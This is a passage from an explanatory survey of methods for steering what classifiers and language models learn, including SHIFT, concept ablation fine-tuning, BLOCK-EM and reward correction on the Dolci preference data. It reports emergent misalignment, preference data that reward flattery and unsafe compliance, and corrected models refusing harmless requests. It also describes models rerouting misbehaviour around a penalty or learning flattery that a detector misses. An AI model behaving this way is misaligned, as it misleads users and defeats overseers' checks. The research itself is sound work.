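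Some newer methods do not need a direction. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to alter an image until the classifier changes its answer. A person then judges whether the relevant property has changed. For example, if a hair-colour classifier changes its answer when a blond woman becomes a blond man, the person judges that the hair is still blond, and the method adds the new image to the training data with the label "blond". The person needs to recognise blond hair, but does not have to name the shortcut or label the images that contain it.

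Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this method with projective compensation, the latent gradient penalty and two methods that rebalance groups of images. They used small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the rebalancing methods, and the generated images gave the most consistent improvement. Delzer and Bender had both helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

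Their practical findings apply particularly to the direction-based methods, which need labels for the shortcut. Automatic clustering of heat maps did not reliably provide these labels when the shortcut was complex or few images lacked it. Images without the shortcut were also so rare in the validation data that choosing settings like $\lambda$ became unreliable.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) automates the search further. One AI model captions the training images, a second scores every image for the 220 to 325 nouns and adjectives that occur often enough in the captions, and statistical tests on the classifier's mistakes pick out suspected shortcuts. A filter then excludes concepts that belong to the object itself. The method varies the remaining concepts at random in every training image and retrains the classifier on the altered images using only the ordinary loss. An earlier experiment also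 penalised the classifier for answering differently on the original and altered images, but this increased the harm from concepts that the filter had wrongly accepted as shortcuts.

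## Guiding what a language model learns from its training data

An expert can review each column of a hospital table, but text has no columns, and nobody can list in advance every property of a biography or a chatbot's answer that a language model might learn to use. Researchers instead search the model for concepts that affect its output, and a person then decides which of them should affect it.

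### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on short biographies. They trained a classifier, a linear layer on top of the small language model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender and profession predicted the label equally well, like the two identical columns.

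Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Re-express the model's activations with sparse autoencoders, whose units are easier to interpret.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each unit were set to zero, using integrated gradients, and keep the units with large effects.
3. Have a person read the text that activates each of these units most, look at the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
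4. Set the irrelevant units to zero and, if necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data.

Step 2 left 67 units. The researchers rejected 55 of them, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The table shows results, in percent, on test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

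| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group, profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Without the 55 rejected units | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Without the 55 units most tied to gender in balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Without 55 neurons chosen the same way | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
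| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The classifier was retrained on the same biased biographies, yet it performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. The rejected units stayed at zero, so the classifier could not relearn gender through them. It also did better on its worst group when people chose which units to reject than when an automatic method chose them using gender labels.

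The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers who judged the units had also built the biased dataset and so knew to look for gender. The autoencoders also missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations, which nobody could inspect. Marks and colleagues had hoped to judge neurons too, but found almost none interpretable. Later studies of other models have reported much better results for neurons, so that comparison might turn out differently now.

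### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT corrects a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent a language model from learning it during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. If $v$ is an unwanted direction of length 1, every forward pass in training replaces the activations $a$ with

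$$a' = a - (v\cdot a)\,v .$$

This resembles the projective correction for image classifiers, but it applies only during training. Suppose a wanted concept $c$ and a shortcut $s$ both equal the outcome in the training data, and a linear layer starts with a weight of 0 on each. Ordinary gradient descent raises both weights to 0.5. If $s$ is removed during training, its weight has no effect on the error and stays at 0, while the weight on $c$ rises to 1. After training, $s$ is present again but doesn't affect the layer's output, because its weight is still 0.

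Someone must first find the direction and decide that it is unwanted. One option is a persona vector, which represents a character trait such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can produce one from a written description of the trait, by comparing average activations with and without the trait. Another option is autoencoder units, which a person can judge as in SHIFT. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) notes that CAFT requires such interpretability work for every new model.

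*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) later studied how narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of the training topic in a model. Applying CAFT at the middle layer reduced them modestly, but substantial traces remained in every model.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

CAFT has attracted most attention as a remedy for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to ordinary questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on a small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds. They also found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

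*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises experiments by Drake and Eberstadt, who removed a persona direction throughout fine-tuning. With low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding task. Removing a random direction left misalignment at 4.4%. When they trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

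Steering the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning instead raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas steering along a random direction lowered it. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the model starts at 0 along $v$ and would fit the fine-tuning data best at 3. The model learns a shift $d$, steering adds $s$ during training, and the error is $(d + s - 3)^2$. When training ends, the steering stops and only $d$ remains.

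| During training | Shift $d$ that the model learns | Error left |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 0 |
| Steering towards the trait, $s = 3$ | 0 | 0 |
| Steering away from the trait, $s = -2$ | 5 | 0 |
| Direction removed | 0 | 9 |
| Penalty of $9d^2$ | 0.3 | 7.29 |

Steering a model away from a trait during training makes it learn more of the trait to fit the data. If a persona vector instead steers the model towards the trait, the model can fit the data without having to learn it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this use of persona vectors as preventative training.

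Removing or penalising the direction also prevents most of the shift, but it leaves an error. Training has no other way to reduce that error in this example, but it would have many in a large network.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found signs of such rerouting. They compared a language model before and after fine-tuning that made it misaligned to find the autoencoder units that had changed most. They kept a unit only if steering along it could make the original model misbehave and steering the other way could repair the misaligned one, so nobody had to judge what the unit meant. They then fine-tuned the original model again, penalizing the square of any change in these units in the harmful direction but not changes in the other direction.

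Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the penalty on six datasets that taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct narrow bad behaviour, such as giving bad financial advice. The penalty cut misalignment outside the narrow task by 93% on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4%. But misalignment returned with prolonged training, and they present evidence that the model had shifted to other units or layers with a similar function.

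Drake and Eberstadt also found that low-rank fine-tuning moved a model's activations towards the persona direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. This suggests that training can change a model in more than one way, so a direction that works for one training method may miss much of the problem under another.

Stopping training early is a much simpler remedy. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that, in seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average before misalignment appeared, though only 75% in the worst run. The paper also reports that CAFT offers a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment, so the interpretability work may be worthwhile when the last few percent of task performance matter.

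### Finding out what preference data teach

Preference data are harder to check than a fine-tuning dataset of insecure code, whose contents the developer knows. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and these pairs may reward properties that nobody intended. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) developed a way to look for these properties before training and applied it to Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs.

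They ran an autoencoder on the answers and grouped units that tend to be active together, which gave 814 candidate concepts. They also sorted the pairs into 512 topics. For each topic and concept, they measured how much more often the concept appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same measure for the rest of the dataset. They did this because preferred answers may be longer, which would make many concepts appear more often in them. For example, if flattery appears only in the preferred answer in 35% of physics pairs and only in the rejected answer in 5%, the gap is 30 points. If the shares elsewhere are 10% and 5%, the gap there is 5 points, and the difference is $30 - 5 = 25$ points.

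A viewer shows the user the strongest combinations, with example answers and labels written by a language model. Another view starts from the prompt and can show, for example, whether the data reward refusing only dangerous requests or harmless ones too.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The overall view's predictions explained 90% of the variance in how concepts actually changed, and the prompt-based view's predictions explained 58%. Among other things, the viewer showed that Dolci rewards complying with some unsafe requests and flattering people who ask about physics.

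### Deriving the reward correction

Preference training can be described as maximising a reward $r(y)$ for each answer $y$ while limiting how far the model's probabilities $\pi(y)$ move from their starting values $\pi_0(y)$. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the cost of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. This means that $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every answer, so

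$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is called an exponential tilt of the starting distribution. Now suppose the reward is the intended reward plus $\lambda s(y)$, where $s$ is a score for an unwanted concept. The tilt then splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{intended}}(y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda s(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

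The last factor is the incentive to show the concept. Dividing by it gives the same result as training with the corrected reward

$$r' = r - \lambda s .$$

Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely before training, but one flatters the user and the data add a reward of 1.1 for that. Since $e^{1.1} \approx 3$, training makes the flattering answer about three times as likely as the other, 75% against 25%. If $s$ is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the other, setting $\lambda = 1.1$ restores the even split. Doubling $\lambda$ reverses the preference, making the flattering answer less likely than it was before training.

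Dolci's developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, the correction then adds $\lambda$ times the score difference (preferred minus rejected) to the model's preference for the preferred answer. If the preferred answer is more flattering, flattery already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from the pair.

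Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a concept, and list three other ways to do it:

- Steering moves the model's activations towards the concept during training, as in the earlier example.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompt, such as to use bold type heavily, so that the model need not learn to do so unprompted. The instruction is absent in use.
- Filtering deletes the pairs, or just the words, in which the concept appears.

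### Five planted traits

They first tested these methods on traits they had planted in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and working the word "goblin" into explanations. To plant them, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts used for initial fine-tuning and created new pairs for 5% of the preference prompts. Goblins then appeared in half of the model's answers on a set of benchmark tasks.

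All four methods reduced the traits, though by different amounts. Deleting words was less reliable for broad traits such as formality, which do not depend on a few words. The test was easier than real use because the researchers knew which traits to remove and had examples for computing each trait's direction. These directions detected the traits almost perfectly, with F1 scores of at least 0.96.

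### Results on the original preference data

The harder test was to correct what a model learns from Dolci itself. Bhalla and colleagues began with five formatting habits: bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and long dashes. Correcting the reward and deleting individual words worked best, but correcting one habit usually reduced the others too. Autoencoder units were more specific than other detectors but had a smaller overall effect. The effect was probably smaller because an autoencoder may use different units for bold type in different contexts, so a correction based on one unit misses the rest.

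They then tried to make models refuse more harmful requests. They reversed the sign of the correction to reward refusals. The filter instead deleted the 5% of pairs that most clearly favoured complying over refusing. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of responses that were harmful, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. The last two columns show the best setting tested for each method.

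| Model | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Filtered pairs | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

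The corrected reward produced the fewest harmful responses, and accuracy on reasoning tasks stayed within about one point of that under ordinary preference training. But three of the four models refused more harmless requests than they had before preference training. Filtering reduced harmful responses less but also led to a smaller increase in these refusals, so a developer who cares about both might prefer it.

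Steering worked less well at first. Bhalla and colleagues steered the model away from refusal on preferred answers, hoping it would learn to refuse more to compensate, but this weakened the effect of the refusal direction. Steering on rejected answers, to account for the data's preference against refusing, worked better. In the largest model, it reduced harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the original version.

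The corrections were least effective for behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts. The table shows the best result for each of four such behaviours, tested on 100 prompts each.

| Behaviour | Before preference training | Ordinary preference training | Best correction | Share of increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web addresses (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praise for physics questions (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
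| Naming the benchmark a question describes | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Crude fan fiction (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |

Only the reduction in invented web addresses was statistically significant. The researchers achieved it by deleting 9,732 pairs whose preferred answers contained web addresses, but the model still invented 354 addresses. They suggest that the model also learned to do this from related behaviours elsewhere in the data.

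Strengthening a trait could be easier, but it could also lower reasoning accuracy. Rewarding playfulness throughout training made answers steadily more playful, but lowered average accuracy on reasoning tasks by 0.3 points at the weakest setting and 10.7 at the strongest. Rewarding a poetic style only on creative-writing pairs changed average accuracy by at most one point.

### What the person contributes

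For the EYE penalty, experts listed relevant features before training, without needing to see what a model had learned. Here the person judges concepts that a model or dataset already contains, as the doctors did with the asthma rule, so they can catch a problem that nobody thought to list, such as invented web addresses.

Unlike a list, the viewer shows whether the data reward or discourage a concept, which would expose an error like the negative weight on asthma. It also shows where this happens, so a user can object to flattery in physics answers without objecting to politeness in general.

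However, a doctor who lists "age" knows what that column means, while someone who judges an autoencoder unit relies on a few examples and perhaps a machine-written label. In both SHIFT and the Dolci study, the researchers did the judging themselves. Neither study shows how well outside experts would do, or how often two of them would agree.

### When the score falls more than the behaviour

An imprecise label can make a correction remove something useful. Suppose a flattering answer has a flattery score of 1 and a merely polite answer has a score of 0.4. With $\lambda = 1.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the correction multiplies the odds of the polite answer against a blunt one by $e^{-0.44}$, or about 0.64. A person who approved the correction after reading clear examples of flattery might not notice this effect. The formatting tests show the same problem, since some detectors of a single habit responded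 to heavy formatting in general.

The detector can also miss part of the behaviour. For example, a plain answer and two flattering ones might be equally likely before training, with each flattering answer getting an extra reward of 1.1. The detector gives a score of 1 to the obviously flattering answer and 0 to the subtly flattering one.

| Answer | Share after ordinary training | Share after reward correction |
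|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14% | 20% |
| Obvious flattery | 43% | 20% |
| Subtle flattery | 43% | 60% |
| Average flattery score | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| All flattery | 86% | 80% |

The average score falls by more than half, but the model flatters the user nearly as often as before. Correcting the reward has mainly taught it a form of flattery that the detector misses.

For the refusal experiments, Bhalla and colleagues computed all scores before training, using a frozen copy of the model, so the model could not lower them by changing its activations, as it could with a penalty on live activations like the one in *BLOCK-EM*. But frozen scores do not help if the detector misses subtle flattery from the start, and finding such misses requires a separate measure of the behaviour. A simple text search is enough for bold type, but for flattery the researchers had to rely on another language model's judgement,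 which can also miss some kinds of flattery.
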